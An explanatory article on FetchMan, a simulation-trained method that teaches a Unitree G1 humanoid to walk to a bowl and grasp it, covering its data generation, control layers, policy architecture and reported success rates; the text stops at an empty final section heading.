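# FetchMan: training a humanoid robot in simulation to walk to an object and grasp it

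## The task, the robot and the terms needed

FetchMan is a method for training a humanoid robot, entirely in computer simulation, to walk to an object and pick it up. In tests, a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, had to walk to a bowl, grasp it and lift it in a real room not used in training. It succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%). Because the sample is small, the standard error is about eight percentage points. Nobody had steered the real robot through the task beforehand, and it had not practised on real bowls.

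Rayyan, Li, Argus, Y. Jiang, Yu, C. Jiang and Cui developed FetchMan at UCLA, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and published it in August 2026. FetchMan uses simulated scenes and objects from *MolmoSpaces*, an open collection by Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, to which Omar Rayyan, Max Argus and Yuchen Cui also contributed. On 6 September, Adrien (2026) wrote in *Ce robot a appris dans 150 000 mondes virtuels avant d’agir*, on the French site Techno-Science, that the success rate still had to improve a lot before anyone could rely on such a robot in ordinary places.

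Nirvana provided the robot. Funding included gifts from Cisco Research and a grant under SAFRON, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA. DARPA describes the programme as concerned with assurance for robots that run on foundation models, the very large pre-trained networks behind today's chatbots. These models can produce wrong outputs with high confidence and can be deliberately manipulated. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reported a general limit of $300,000 per award for a year-long study, which is not the size of this particular grant. FetchMan is only loosely related to the programme's aim, because the bowl-fetching robot takes no instructions in language and the work tries to make it succeed at its task rather than guarantee how it behaves.

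The robot is Unitree's G1, which the company lists at 1.32 metres tall and about 35 kilograms, with 23 to 43 motorised joints depending on the version. Prices start at $13,500, but owners cannot program the cheapest version, so a laboratory needs the EDU model, which Unitree prices on request. The arm's payload and reach matter more for fetching. An arm can carry at most two or three kilograms, which is plenty for a bowl. The listed "arm span" is about 0.45 metres, presumably the length of one arm, so the robot has to stand close to an object to grasp it.

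### Why walking and grasping are harder together

Roboticists call moving around *locomotion* and handling objects *manipulation*, and a task that needs both *loco-manipulation*. An arm bolted to a bench always reaches from the same spot, but a walking robot reaches from wherever it stops. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, had a G1 carry out four tasks that involved one to five metres of walking, such as taking a pillow to a bed, and found that a poor stopping position made the rest of the task infeasible. The stopping position also varied from trial to trial, so the robot had to cope with different viewpoints and arrangements. FetchMan's robot gets no outside signal that it is close enough to reach, so it has to judge this from its camera images. Before the last stage of its training, it would reach as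 soon as the bowl was nearby, and miss.

The cameras make the task harder because they are mounted on the robot's head and wrists and move with its body. Each step shifts and tilts the picture, so a bowl that has not moved appears in a different place and at a different size. A camera on a stand beside a fixed arm doesn't have this problem. Shi and colleagues say that whole-body movement amplifies every difference in viewpoint, which is one reason why lessons from human demonstrations transfer poorly to humanoids.

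The robot must also keep its balance. A humanoid standing still stays up by keeping its weight over its feet, and stretching an arm forward or lifting an object shifts that weight. The object's mass also changes how momentum, joint effort and ground contact combine to keep the robot upright. *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass* (2026) describes balancing while handling objects as a significant open challenge, especially with heavy loads. FetchMan faces a mild form of this problem because a bowl weighs little, and it leaves balance to a separate, ready-made program that moves the legs.

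### Why demonstrations are scarce

Robots that handle objects mostly learn from examples, which are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares this to puppeteering and considers it hopelessly slow. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) uses an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large model of language and images. The largest teleoperated robot dataset at the time held about one year of data.

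Goldberg's extrapolation that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years off at current rates is more useful as a provocation than as a forecast, because those rates have changed. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports that a centre with more than 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data, or almost three and a half years. But the centre's public dataset, RoboMIND, consists of two-armed manipulation, and most existing datasets are similarly limited to robot arms or humanoids with limited capabilities, according to *Humanoid Everyday* (2025).

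One reason is that a humanoid may fall over when it fails, whereas an arm that fumbles a cup stays where it is. As Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *OASIS*, an operator then has to lift the humanoid, put the props back and start again. Yu and colleagues, who work mainly at China Telecom's AI institute, compared teleoperating a real robot with teleoperating a simulated G1, which restarts at a click. For 50 successful demonstrations of putting a cup in a box, the real robot needed 17.5 minutes and the simulated one 15.2. For kneeling and wiping under a table, the times were 44.8 and 28.4 minutes. The real robot also damaged a monitor by pressing too hard while wiping it. Simulation was faster, but by less than a factor of two on every task, because a person still has to steer each simulated demonstration as it happens.

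Walking makes teleoperation slower still. In *HumanoidUMI*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed two operators using TWIST2, a leading system for teleoperating humanoids. In ten minutes, the experienced operator recorded 30 usable demonstrations of a two-handed task and 23 of throwing rubbish away, but only five of walking forward and handing over a cup of coffee. The novice recorded 25, 17 and one. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only two people for ten minutes per task, and Wang and colleagues ran it to show the advantage of their own method, in which a person wears the sensors and no robot takes part. But both operators recorded far fewer demonstrations of the coffee task, even though it did not include picking the cup up after the walk. At the experienced operator's pace, recording 150,000 such demonstrations, the number FetchMan copies, would take 5,000 hours. At the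 faster pace of Shi and colleagues, who averaged 62 seconds per demonstration, it would take about 2,600 hours.

Collecting enough hours of teleoperation is becoming less of an obstacle. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) offers more than 500 hours of people teleoperating G1 robots in homes in Southeast Asia, not far below FetchMan's roughly 650 hours of simulated demonstrations. Variety is harder to get, because teleoperation needs the robot, its safety equipment and its operator in the same place. Shi and colleagues describe most teleoperation as confined to laboratories for this reason, whereas nearly every FetchMan demonstration has its own scene. An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some direct evidence that variety matters. They added 300 demonstrations by people wearing cameras to 100 by a teleoperated robot, and varied only the number of places where the people recorded theirs. In a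 place new to the robot, the score (which gives credit for partly completed tasks) rose with each added place and reached 82.5% with three, against 57.5% for the robot demonstrations alone.

### Why simulation worked for walking first

A simulator can supply training data in both quantity and variety, and simulators have done this for walking for years. Goldberg, who is sceptical about simulated manipulation, grants that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. A program that only controls walking can work from joint angles and balance readings. It needs little information about the room beyond the floor, and none about what the furniture looks like.

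Grasping needs more accurate simulated physics. Whether an object stays in the hand depends on contact between small patches of surface, on slight deformations of the material and on friction that changes from moment to moment. These are hard to measure and model, and according to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. *Sim-to-real transfer*, which means using what a network learned in simulation on a real robot, has to work despite such errors. Researchers call the sum of these errors the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines it as the difference between simulated and real environments in dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and lists contact and realistic rendering among its unsolved parts. A bowl is among the easier objects to simulate grasping because it is rigid, so success with a bowl is little evidence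 that the robot could grasp a towel.

When a robot steers by camera, the simulated images matter as much as the simulated contacts. Yu and colleagues trained a G1 on simulated demonstrations of putting a cup in a box. The real robot succeeded in eight of ten trials when they randomly varied the textures, lighting and camera placement across demonstrations, and in none of ten when they kept these the same. Varied images require varied rooms and objects, each of which needs a shape, a surface, a weight and a friction value. Building such scenes by hand is slow, and Kim and colleagues motivated their work by arguing that existing robot benchmarks under-represent the range of layouts and object shapes found in real places.

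Other walking robots got past these obstacles before FetchMan. In *VIRAL* (2025), a G1 that had learned to see and act in simulation walked back and forth between tables, placing and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles without any real-world training. The robot in *OASIS* also learned only from simulated data. Both approaches still take labour, though. *OASIS* needs a human operator to provide demonstrations, and Yu and colleagues argue that *VIRAL* needs carefully designed rewards and a long training run for each new behaviour.

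### The method in three steps

FetchMan first generates its examples in simulation. A hand-written program, the *scripted demonstrator*, repeatedly makes the robot walk to the bowl, reach for it, grasp it and lift it in simulated rooms, without a person steering. The program can do this reliably enough because the simulator gives it the bowl's exact position, which a real robot would have to work out from images. Each run records the simulated robot's camera images and joint sensor readings at every moment, along with the command the demonstrator issued.

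A neural network then learns to issue the same commands from the camera images and joint readings, without the exact positions. A network that turns what a robot senses into commands is called a *policy*, and training it to reproduce recorded commands is called *behaviour cloning*. Training scores the policy only on how closely its commands match the recorded ones. A reach that follows the demonstrator almost perfectly but ends two centimetres short therefore counts as a small error, even though the robot fails to pick up the bowl.

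The last step corrects for that by *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error. The policy makes many attempts in simulation, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the commands that led to high rewards more likely and the others less likely. In FetchMan the reward is 1 if the robot fetches the bowl and 0 if it does not. The policy can now depart from the demonstrator where that works better. Copying has to come first and produce a policy that already succeeds fairly often, because a policy that never succeeds gets only zeros and has nothing to learn from. The team calls the policy FetchMan-BC after behaviour cloning alone, and FetchMan after reinforcement learning as well.

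Either version of the policy can run on the real G1 unchanged. Roboticists call this *zero-shot transfer*, meaning that the policy is trained with no real-world data, not even for fine-tuning.

The paper reports two kinds of success rate, both measured in simulation and on the real robot. The *loco-manipulation success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot starts away from the object, walks to it, and grasps and lifts it. The 73.3% is one such rate. The *manipulation success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot grasps and lifts the object after starting at the *grasp standoff*, the standing position near the object from which the scripted demonstrator begins to reach.

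Comparing the two rates helps to locate a fault. If a policy grasps well from the standoff but often fails the whole task, the problem is probably in the walk or in the switch from walking to reaching. The whole-task rate can be higher than the manipulation rate, even though every fetch includes a grasp. In the whole task, the policy determines where the robot stops, and the robot can grasp more often from a good stopping place than from the position where the testers put it.

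## What the robot sees, what it commands and how the network decides

In *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the scripted demonstrator and the policy both control the robot by sending it 15 numbers ten times a second, so the policy can copy the demonstrator's recorded commands directly. The policy chooses its commands using only two images and 14 measurements of the robot's own body.

### Two images and 14 body readings

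Both images are in colour, 384 pixels wide and 224 high. One comes from a camera on the wrist and the other from a fisheye camera on the head, whose lens covers a very wide angle but bends straight lines. The 14 measurements are the height of the robot's base (roughly, its pelvis), the base's sideways and forward lean (roll and pitch), the angles of three waist joints and seven right-arm joints, and how far the gripper is open.

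The body readings help the network interpret the images. Neither camera measures distance, so the network has to infer how far away the bowl is from its size and position in the image. That inference depends on the head's position and tilt, which follow mostly from the base height, the lean and the waist angles.

The policy gets no map, object position, compass heading, leg angles or walking speed. It also gets no earlier images, so it bases every prediction on a single moment. If the bowl drops out of both images, the policy has no record of where the bowl was. Nor does it have a record of which phase of the fetch it has reached, which limits how much it can learn by copying.

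### Fifteen commands instead of 29 torques

This version of the G1 has 29 joints: 12 in the legs, three in the waist and 14 in the arms. FetchMan's policy produces 150 numbers per second. The most direct way to control the joints, outputting a torque (a turning force) for each one at every step of the simulated physics, would require 5,800 numbers per second, because the physics advances 200 times a second.

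| Command | Numbers | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| Walking velocity: forward, sideways, turning | 3 | Lower-body controller |
| Base height | 1 | Lower-body controller |
| Waist joint angles | 3 | Joint controllers |
| Right-arm joint angles | 7 | Joint controllers |
| Gripper opening | 1 | Joint controller |

The four base commands replace the 12 leg joints, and the left arm gets no commands. Rayyan and colleagues say this smaller set of commands makes both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning feasible at their scale. They didn't train a torque-based policy for comparison, but the claim is plausible, since such a policy would have to learn to balance while it learned to grasp.

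Several layers of control turn the commands into movement. The policy issues commands at 10 Hz (ten times a second). The lower-body controller, a separately trained program, runs at 50 Hz and works out how the legs should move to follow the four base commands. The waist, arm and gripper commands bypass it and go straight to simple joint controllers, which compute a torque from the formula

$$\text{torque} = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

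where $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion so that the joint doesn't overshoot and swing back. In simulation, all of this ends in torques at the 200 Hz physics rate.

### The controller that moves the legs

Rayyan and colleagues call their lower-body controller SONIC, the name of a system from NVIDIA. For that system, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (*SONIC*, 2025) trained one network of 42 million parameters to make a simulated G1 imitate human movement. They started from about 700 hours of motion capture and rewarded the network for staying close to the recorded motion. The network controls the whole body, including the arms. On a real G1, it completed 123 of 124 test movements.

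FetchMan probably uses what Rayyan and colleagues call a "decoupled balance-and-walking pair" rather than SONIC, so the results of Luo and colleagues may not carry over to it. In the pair they describe, a fixed threshold on the commanded velocity determines which of the two controllers runs. NVIDIA has a controller of that kind, Decoupled WBC (whole-body control), which its *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* lists as a separate family in the same codebase as SONIC. According to NVIDIA's *Decoupled WBC* page, an operator can move the robot forwards, backwards and sideways, turn it, and raise or lower its base, which are FetchMan's four base commands. Others also mix up the names. The software described in Strands Labs' guide *WBC (Whole-Body-Control)* runs the decoupled pair but accepts "sonic" as a shorthand for it.

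According to Strands Labs' guide, the pair's inputs include the commanded velocity and height, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and the pair's own previous output, all for the last six steps. At 50 Hz, six steps cover about an eighth of a second, so the leg control has a short memory even though the policy has none. The pair outputs target angles for the 12 leg joints and the three waist joints. FetchMan sends its own waist targets, so it presumably ignores the pair's.

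The balance network runs when the size of the velocity command is at most 0.05, and the walking network runs above that. If FetchMan uses the same threshold, its policy can't make the robot walk very slowly, because a command of 0.04 metres per second would leave it standing still. A small error during a grasp could be worse, because a command of 0.06 instead of zero would start the robot stepping.

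The robot also may not move exactly as commanded. In Strands Labs' simulated example, it moves at about 0.38 metres per second when the command is 0.5. A policy with cameras can correct for this, because the next images show that the bowl is still some way off and the policy can command the robot to keep walking.

Rayyan and colleagues argue that because the policy trains with the same controller that runs on the real robot, the controller's response to commands is a fixed property of the system and doesn't add to the reality gap. This seems right about the software but too strong about the robot, because real floors and motors differ from simulated ones. When Luo and colleagues ran their own controller in both settings, the average position error of the feet rose from 29.0 millimetres in simulation to 53.7 on the real robot, while that of the upper body barely changed (21.8 against 22.2).

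Keeping the controller fixed also limits what the robot can do. The policy can lower the base or bend the waist to extend the robot's reach, but it can't widen the stance, brace against a heavy object or adapt the gait. It also can't recover from a disturbance that the controller can't handle. These limits matter little when the robot picks up a light object such as a bowl, but they would matter if it had to lift a full bucket.

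Rayyan and colleagues describe the alternative as going back to 29 torques and learning balance from scratch. Luo and colleagues found an intermediate option by connecting SONIC to a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. The model output 78 numbers at a time: a 64-number code for whole-body motion and 14 hand joint angles. After training on 200 demonstrations, the robot walked to a bin and opened it by stepping on the pedal in seven of ten trials. A policy limited to FetchMan's base commands would struggle to do this because it can't place a foot. When the model had to output explicit body poses instead of the code, the robot succeeded in only two of ten trials. With the 78-number output, FetchMan would have to predict more than five times as many numbers as it does now, and someone would have to write a demonstrator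 that produces whole-body motion.

### From images to tokens

The policy first passes each image through DINOv3 ViT-B/16, an image encoder from Meta that turns pictures into lists of numbers, which other networks can use more easily than raw pixels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on images without human labels, then trained smaller models, including ViT-B/16, to reproduce what the large one had learned.

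The encoder divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, hence the "16" in the name. A FetchMan image is 14 patches high and 24 wide, or 336 patches in total. For each patch, the encoder outputs a *token*, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the whole image. Two cameras give 672 tokens, and a small network turns the 14 body readings into one more, for a total of 673.

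Using a token for every patch preserves where things are, and a robot needs to locate the bowl's rim as well as detect the bowl. Siméoni and colleagues found that in large models, the patch descriptions that carry this detail got worse as training went on, so they added a training phase called Gram anchoring to repair them.

FetchMan keeps the encoder *frozen*, meaning its parameters don't change during robot training. Siméoni and colleagues designed the encoder to be used this way. Freezing saves computation and should also prevent the encoder from adapting to quirks of the simulator's graphics that don't appear in real rooms. Based on tests with a different encoder, Rayyan and colleagues consider the choice of encoder essential for transfer to the real robot.

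The rest of the design resembles the robot policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of two-armed robots at a table. Those policies condense each image into a single token, adjust the encoder during training, and use observations from two moments, whereas FetchMan uses one. With one token per image, a second moment adds few tokens. In FetchMan it would add another 672 to every training step, and Rayyan and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test a policy with a short history.

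A *transformer*, the type of network behind today's chatbots, turns the 673 observation tokens into commands. It predicts 16 commands at a time, in a block called an *action chunk*. Each command starts as its own token. The transformer uses cross-attention to compute how relevant each observation token is to that command, and weights the tokens accordingly. The version of FetchMan for many kinds of object also takes the object's name as text.

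### From noise to a chunk of commands

A chunk consists of 16 commands of 15 numbers each, or 240 numbers. Training the network to minimise its average squared error against the demonstrator's chunk would produce bad predictions when several different actions are reasonable. The demonstrator picks at random among the grasps it can reach, so in nearly identical situations it may go for the left side of the rim or the right. The average of the two has the smallest squared error, so the network would learn to predict it and the gripper would head for the space in between.

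*Flow matching* avoids this by training the network to sample from the range of chunks the demonstrator might have issued. The network starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a plausible chunk. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used the technique for a general-purpose robot model in *π0*, and *ACG* (2025) describes the same method for action chunks.

For one training example, take the demonstrator's chunk $A$ and draw 240 random numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve. Then pick a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

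$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrator's chunk. In between, it moves along a straight line at constant speed, with velocity $A - \epsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$ (the images and body readings), and has to predict that velocity. Training minimises

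$$\left\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

averaged over many chunks, noise draws and values of $\tau$. (Black and colleagues print the target the other way round, as $\epsilon - A$. That must be a slip, since under their own rule for generating actions it would lead away from the demonstrator's chunk. *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives it as data minus noise.)

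On the robot there is no demonstrator's chunk to aim for. The policy draws fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves the noise a short way in that direction, and repeats:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size. Black and colleagues use ten steps of 0.1; Rayyan and colleagues don't say how many they use. Suppose one of the 240 numbers starts at −1.10 and the right value is 0.30. The correct velocity is 1.40, so each of ten steps adds 0.14, and the number reaches 0.30 after the last step.

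In practice the path bends a little. Early on, the mixture is nearly all noise and fits a left-hand grasp about as well as a right-hand one, so the best velocity the network can predict is an average over both. Over later steps, the mixture starts to resemble one grasp more than the other, and the predicted velocity points more towards that grasp. Averaging therefore does less harm than it did in direct prediction, because it affects the direction of the early steps and not the final commands. Different starting noise can lead to a different grasp.

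Training on straight lines to single examples should still give the right mix of outcomes. The ideal velocity at each point is an average over all the examples that could have led there, which nobody can compute directly, but *StocBench* (2026) explains that training on single examples has the same best solution as training on that average. The resulting paths also tend to stay fairly straight, so a few steps are accurate enough. Taking fewer steps saves time because the transformer has to run once per step, while the image encoder runs only once per chunk.

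### Delta actions

Eleven of the 15 numbers in each command are *delta actions*: the base height, the three waist angles and the seven arm angles. For these, the network predicts how far each target is from the position the robot measured at the start of the chunk. If a joint is at 0.50 radians and should move to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, the network predicts 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the control software adds the 0.50 back. The network predicts the three walking velocities and the gripper opening as absolute values.

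The word "delta" has another meaning in some robotics papers. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) uses it for a change from the robot's position when each command is sent, and uses "relative" for FetchMan's kind of action, which is measured from the position at the start of the chunk. The difference matters when a joint lags. Suppose the arm covers only 90% of each movement requested. After eight step-by-step changes of 0.02 radians, it has moved 0.144 radians instead of 0.16, and no later command corrects the shortfall. With targets measured from the start of the chunk, the eighth target is still 0.16 radians, and the joint controller keeps moving the arm towards it. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compared such choices on real robot arms and in simulation, and found that measuring from the start of the chunk works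 better than going step by step.

Unlike absolute targets, relative targets start near zero and grow along the chunk, so the network can predict a small movement without first having to reproduce the arm's current posture. Rayyan and colleagues found that absolute targets did much worse on the real robot.

### One cycle in numbers

At the start of each cycle, the policy takes one pair of images and one set of body readings and generates 16 commands, enough for 1.6 seconds. Each command lasts a tenth of a second, or five steps of the lower-body controller and 20 steps of simulated physics. The robot carries out the first eight commands, which takes 0.8 seconds, and the policy then discards the rest and generates 16 new ones from the latest observation. The demonstrations last about 16 seconds on average (650 hours divided by 150,000), so a fetch of that length takes about 20 cycles.

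Within a cycle, the lower-body controller keeps reacting to the robot's balance, but the cameras have no influence. At the 0.38 metres per second of Strands Labs' example, the robot would walk about 30 centimetres before the policy used new images. If somebody moved the bowl just after a prediction, the hand would keep moving towards the old position for most of a second. Predicting more often would shorten the delay, but each new chunk starts from new noise, and the policy has no memory of which grasp it was attempting, so it has to infer that from the images and the arm's current position.

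## How the 150,000 scenes and demonstrations are made

The scripted demonstrator needs furnished rooms, bowls and a list of ways to hold each bowl. All of these come from MolmoSpaces, a collection by Kim and colleagues of about 232,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 object models and 42 million grasps. Each grasp is a position and orientation from which a gripper can close on an object and hold it. The grasps cover about 48,000 of the objects, with an average of nearly 900 each.

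### How a program furnishes a house

FetchMan uses three of the scene sets in MolmoSpaces. The smallest, ProcTHOR-10k, consists of houses with one to ten rooms. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) generated 10,000 of them in an hour on a workstation with four graphics cards. Its program takes a short specification, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. It then draws the outline of the house, divides it into rooms and determines which rooms share a door.

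Next, the program adds furniture. In each round, it usually takes the largest free rectangle on the floor, chooses something that fits there and belongs in that kind of room, and subtracts the space it occupies. Most rooms get seven rounds. The program places things that go together, such as a table and its chairs, as a group. It leaves 35 centimetres free around furniture in the middle of a room and 50 centimetres in front of furniture against a wall, so that a robot can get past. Finally, it puts small objects such as cups on top of the furniture.

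The second set, ProcTHOR-Objaverse, has about 110,000 houses. It follows the same rules but adds objects from Objaverse, a large online collection of 3D models. Many Objaverse files don't suit a simulated room because they contain several objects, have an implausible size or look crude. Kim and colleagues filtered 625,000 models down to about 129,000 and used about 92,000 of them in these houses.

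Another 110,000 scenes come from an extended version of Holodeck. The original *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to design rooms. GPT-4 specifies relations between objects, such as a coffee table in front of a sofa, because objects often collide or end up outside the walls when a language model gives their coordinates directly. A separate program then spends 30 seconds looking for a layout that satisfies as many relations as possible without collisions. Kim and colleagues extended the method to 101 types of place, including museums and cat cafés. They also added invented people's tastes to most of the descriptions; one waiting room, for example, is the favourite of someone who collects vinyl records.

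People shown homes from both generators preferred Holodeck's overall in 64.4% of comparisons. But they judged the homes from above, so the result is weak evidence of how realistic a room looks from the head of a 1.32-metre robot.

FetchMan reports about 150,000 distinct scenes for its 150,000 demonstrations, but doesn't define "distinct". The natural reading is that almost every demonstration takes place in a different generated house. The three sets contain enough houses for this, 232,000 in total, but 150,000 random draws from them would include many repeats and reach only about 110,000 different houses. So either the data generation mostly avoided repeats, or one house with two sets of textures counts as two scenes.

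### Making the objects behave

Objects in a room that looks right can still move unexpectedly once the simulator applies physics. For example, if a bowl slightly overlaps the table it stands on, the simulator may push the two apart so hard that the bowl flies off. Kim and colleagues let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, saved the new positions and then tested the objects. They removed any that kept jittering, any loose object that overlapped a fixed one, and the smaller of any two loose objects that overlapped.

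They also applied an upward force to every loose object and removed any that rose less than five centimetres and was stuck inside another object. Across the three sets FetchMan uses, the pass rates were 94.9% to 99.4% for stability and 98.7% to 99.7% for lifting. The pass rate for a separate test of doors and drawers was only 65.2% in the Holodeck scenes, but this hardly matters for fetching objects such as bowls.

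The lift test shows only that a bowl can leave the table, so Kim and colleagues tested separately whether a gripper could hold each object. They looked for pairs of points on opposite sides of the object, where two fingers could press towards each other. They closed a simulated gripper there, shifted and twisted it, and discarded the grasp if the object slipped. They kept up to 1,000 grasps per object, spread over different positions and directions.

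At first, many of these grasps failed in the scenes. The program had computed them for each object on its own, without gravity or a table, so the gripper often hit the table or lost its hold. Kim and colleagues reduced these failures by favouring grasps that touch the object with the middle of the fingertips.

Their gripper was also a different model from the Dex1-1 on FetchMan's robot, so Rayyan and colleagues removed grasps that don't suit the Dex1-1's shape or that the G1's arm can't reach. They don't mention repeating the slip test with the Dex1-1, so a grasp is first tested with that gripper when the demonstrator tries to use it.

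### One episode from start to finish

FetchMan's program for setting up episodes extends the one from MolmoBot, an earlier project with robot arms and a wheeled robot. The program first loads a house and divides the floor into a grid of free and blocked cells. It enlarges every obstacle by the radius of the G1's footprint, so the robot's centre can be in any free cell without the robot overlapping an obstacle.

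The program next selects a bowl and looks for a starting position in a ring around it. Rayyan and colleagues don't give the ring's inner and outer radii. The robot faces the bowl to within 0.5 radians (29 degrees). The program accepts the first position in which the robot touches nothing and the bowl is visible to the head camera. The demonstrations therefore don't show how to search for a bowl that is behind the robot or in another room.

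The program checks that the robot touches nothing by placing its whole body in the simulated room. Comparing the outlines of the robot and furniture on a floor plan would take less computation, but it would exclude useful positions. For example, when the robot stands at a table with its forearms well above the top, the outlines overlap, so the flat check would count this as a collision. The 3D check lets the robot start much closer to the furniture, which gives the demonstrations a wider range of approaches and prepares the policy for cluttered rooms.

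The demonstrator then plans a route to the grasp standoff with A\*, a standard method for finding short paths. A\* explores the grid outwards from the start and always continues from the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the path from the start to that cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line to the goal. The estimate steers the search towards the goal, so A\* usually doesn't have to explore the whole house. For this step the program enlarges the obstacles further, which keeps the route away from table corners and door frames.

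The program reduces the route to a few straight stretches and sends the lower-body controller the walking velocities for each. It keeps the robot's body turned towards the bowl throughout, so the robot sometimes has to walk sideways or diagonally. Facing the bowl should help keep it in the head camera's view.

At the standoff, the demonstrator chooses a grasp. MolmoSpaces stores each grasp relative to its object, so the program first converts it to a position and orientation in the room:

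$$T_{\text{grasp in room}} = T_{\text{bowl in room}}\; T_{\text{grasp relative to bowl}}$$

Each $T$ is a matrix that describes a position and an orientation. This calculation needs the bowl's exact pose, which is part of the privileged state that the policy never receives.

The next step is *inverse kinematics*, which means working out the joint angles that put the hand where it should be. A grasp fixes six numbers, three for the hand's position and three for its orientation. The right arm has only seven joints, so at a fixed standing height it has little freedom and many grasps are out of reach. The demonstrator therefore solves for the height of the body along with the arm joints. If the bowl is on a low table, for example, the robot can crouch to give its arm a better angle. The demonstrator picks at random from the grasps the robot can reach without hitting itself.

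From here the demonstrator reaches towards the bowl, descends to the grasp, closes the gripper and lifts the bowl. Each of these four phases has a target for the hand, and the next one begins when the hand gets there. The demonstrator keeps track of which phase it is in, but the policy has to infer it.

The program discards an episode if it finds no valid path or no reachable grasp, or if a phase takes too long. Rayyan and colleagues don't report how many episodes were discarded. They also don't list a bowl slipping out of the hand during the lift as a reason, so it is unclear whether that counts as a failure.

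According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), MolmoBot's demonstrator could retry up to three times after a mistake, which gave the policy examples of recovery. Rayyan and colleagues describe no retries. If there were none, FetchMan-BC had almost no examples of what to do after a missed grasp.

### Why a fifth of the episodes skip the walk

The robot carries out the whole fetch in 80% of the episodes. In the other 20%, it starts at the grasp standoff and only has to pick up the bowl. If this ratio holds after the discards, the 150,000 demonstrations include about 120,000 full fetches and 30,000 grasp-only episodes.

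The grasp-only episodes give the policy more practice at the final seconds of the task, where a small error can make the robot miss the bowl. They also start the grasp from more varied postures. In a full fetch, the demonstrator always walks with the arms in the same forward position and the gripper open, so every grasp starts from nearly the same posture. For the grasp-only episodes, the program varies the arm joints around that posture and sets the gripper anywhere from fully open to fully closed.

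The policy controls the arm while the robot walks, and its predictions are never perfect, so the robot may arrive with its elbow slightly too high or its gripper half shut. Training only on full fetches would give the policy no examples of what to do next. The grasp-only episodes include such examples, with the demonstrator opening a closed gripper and reaching from an unusual angle.

### What changes from one episode to the next

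*Domain randomization* addresses the reality gap by varying the simulation's details so widely that a real room looks like one more variation. FetchMan draws new values for all of the following in every episode.

| What varies | Real-world difference it prepares for |
|---|---|
| Textures of walls, floors, counters, tables and doors | Rooms with unfamiliar materials |
| Position, colour and brightness of lights, and whether they cast shadows | Daylight, lamps and different shadows |
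| Tint of the robot's white body | The robot's own arm looking different on camera |
| Field of view and distortion of both cameras | Real lenses that don't match the simulated ones |
| Position and angle of both cameras | Cameras mounted slightly off or knocked out of place |
| Height of the surface under the bowl | Low tables, desks and counters |
| Position of the bowl on that surface | Bowls that stand in slightly different places |
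| Small random errors added to each command | Motors and legs that don't follow commands exactly |

When the program changes the height of a table, it finds every object resting on the table, either directly or on top of other objects, and moves them up or down with it.

The command errors keep pushing the robot slightly off course, so the recordings also show how the demonstrator brings it back. Without these errors, the robot would follow the demonstrator's plan almost exactly, and the policy could do well in training by replaying a typical sequence of movements while mostly ignoring the images.

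Rayyan and colleagues don't mention varying friction or weight, as MolmoBot's data did, so FetchMan probably relies on the differences between bowl models. A real bowl more slippery than any of the simulated ones would then be outside its training. The researchers also didn't test the randomizations one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. The best evidence that varied images matter comes from the *OASIS* experiment, in which the robot failed all ten real trials without them.

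### What 650 hours of data cost

The demonstrations last 15.6 seconds on average, including the grasp-only episodes, which are shorter. If those episodes make up a fifth of the total, a full fetch takes between 15.6 and 19.5 seconds on average. The upper limit assumes that grasp-only episodes take no time. At ten commands per second, the whole set contains about 23 million time steps from which the policy can learn.

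Rayyan and colleagues generated the data on a single NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics card. They report a rate of about 100 episodes per minute, which would produce 150,000 episodes in 25 hours, but they also report a total of about 40 GPU-hours, which works out at 62.5 episodes per minute. They don't explain the difference.

Either figure is much less than the thousands of hours teleoperation would take. If generation took 40 hours, the card produced robot experience about 16 times as fast as a real robot could have. The 40 hours don't include writing the demonstrator or building MolmoSpaces, but that work doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations.

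### Many rooms, one kind of object and one task

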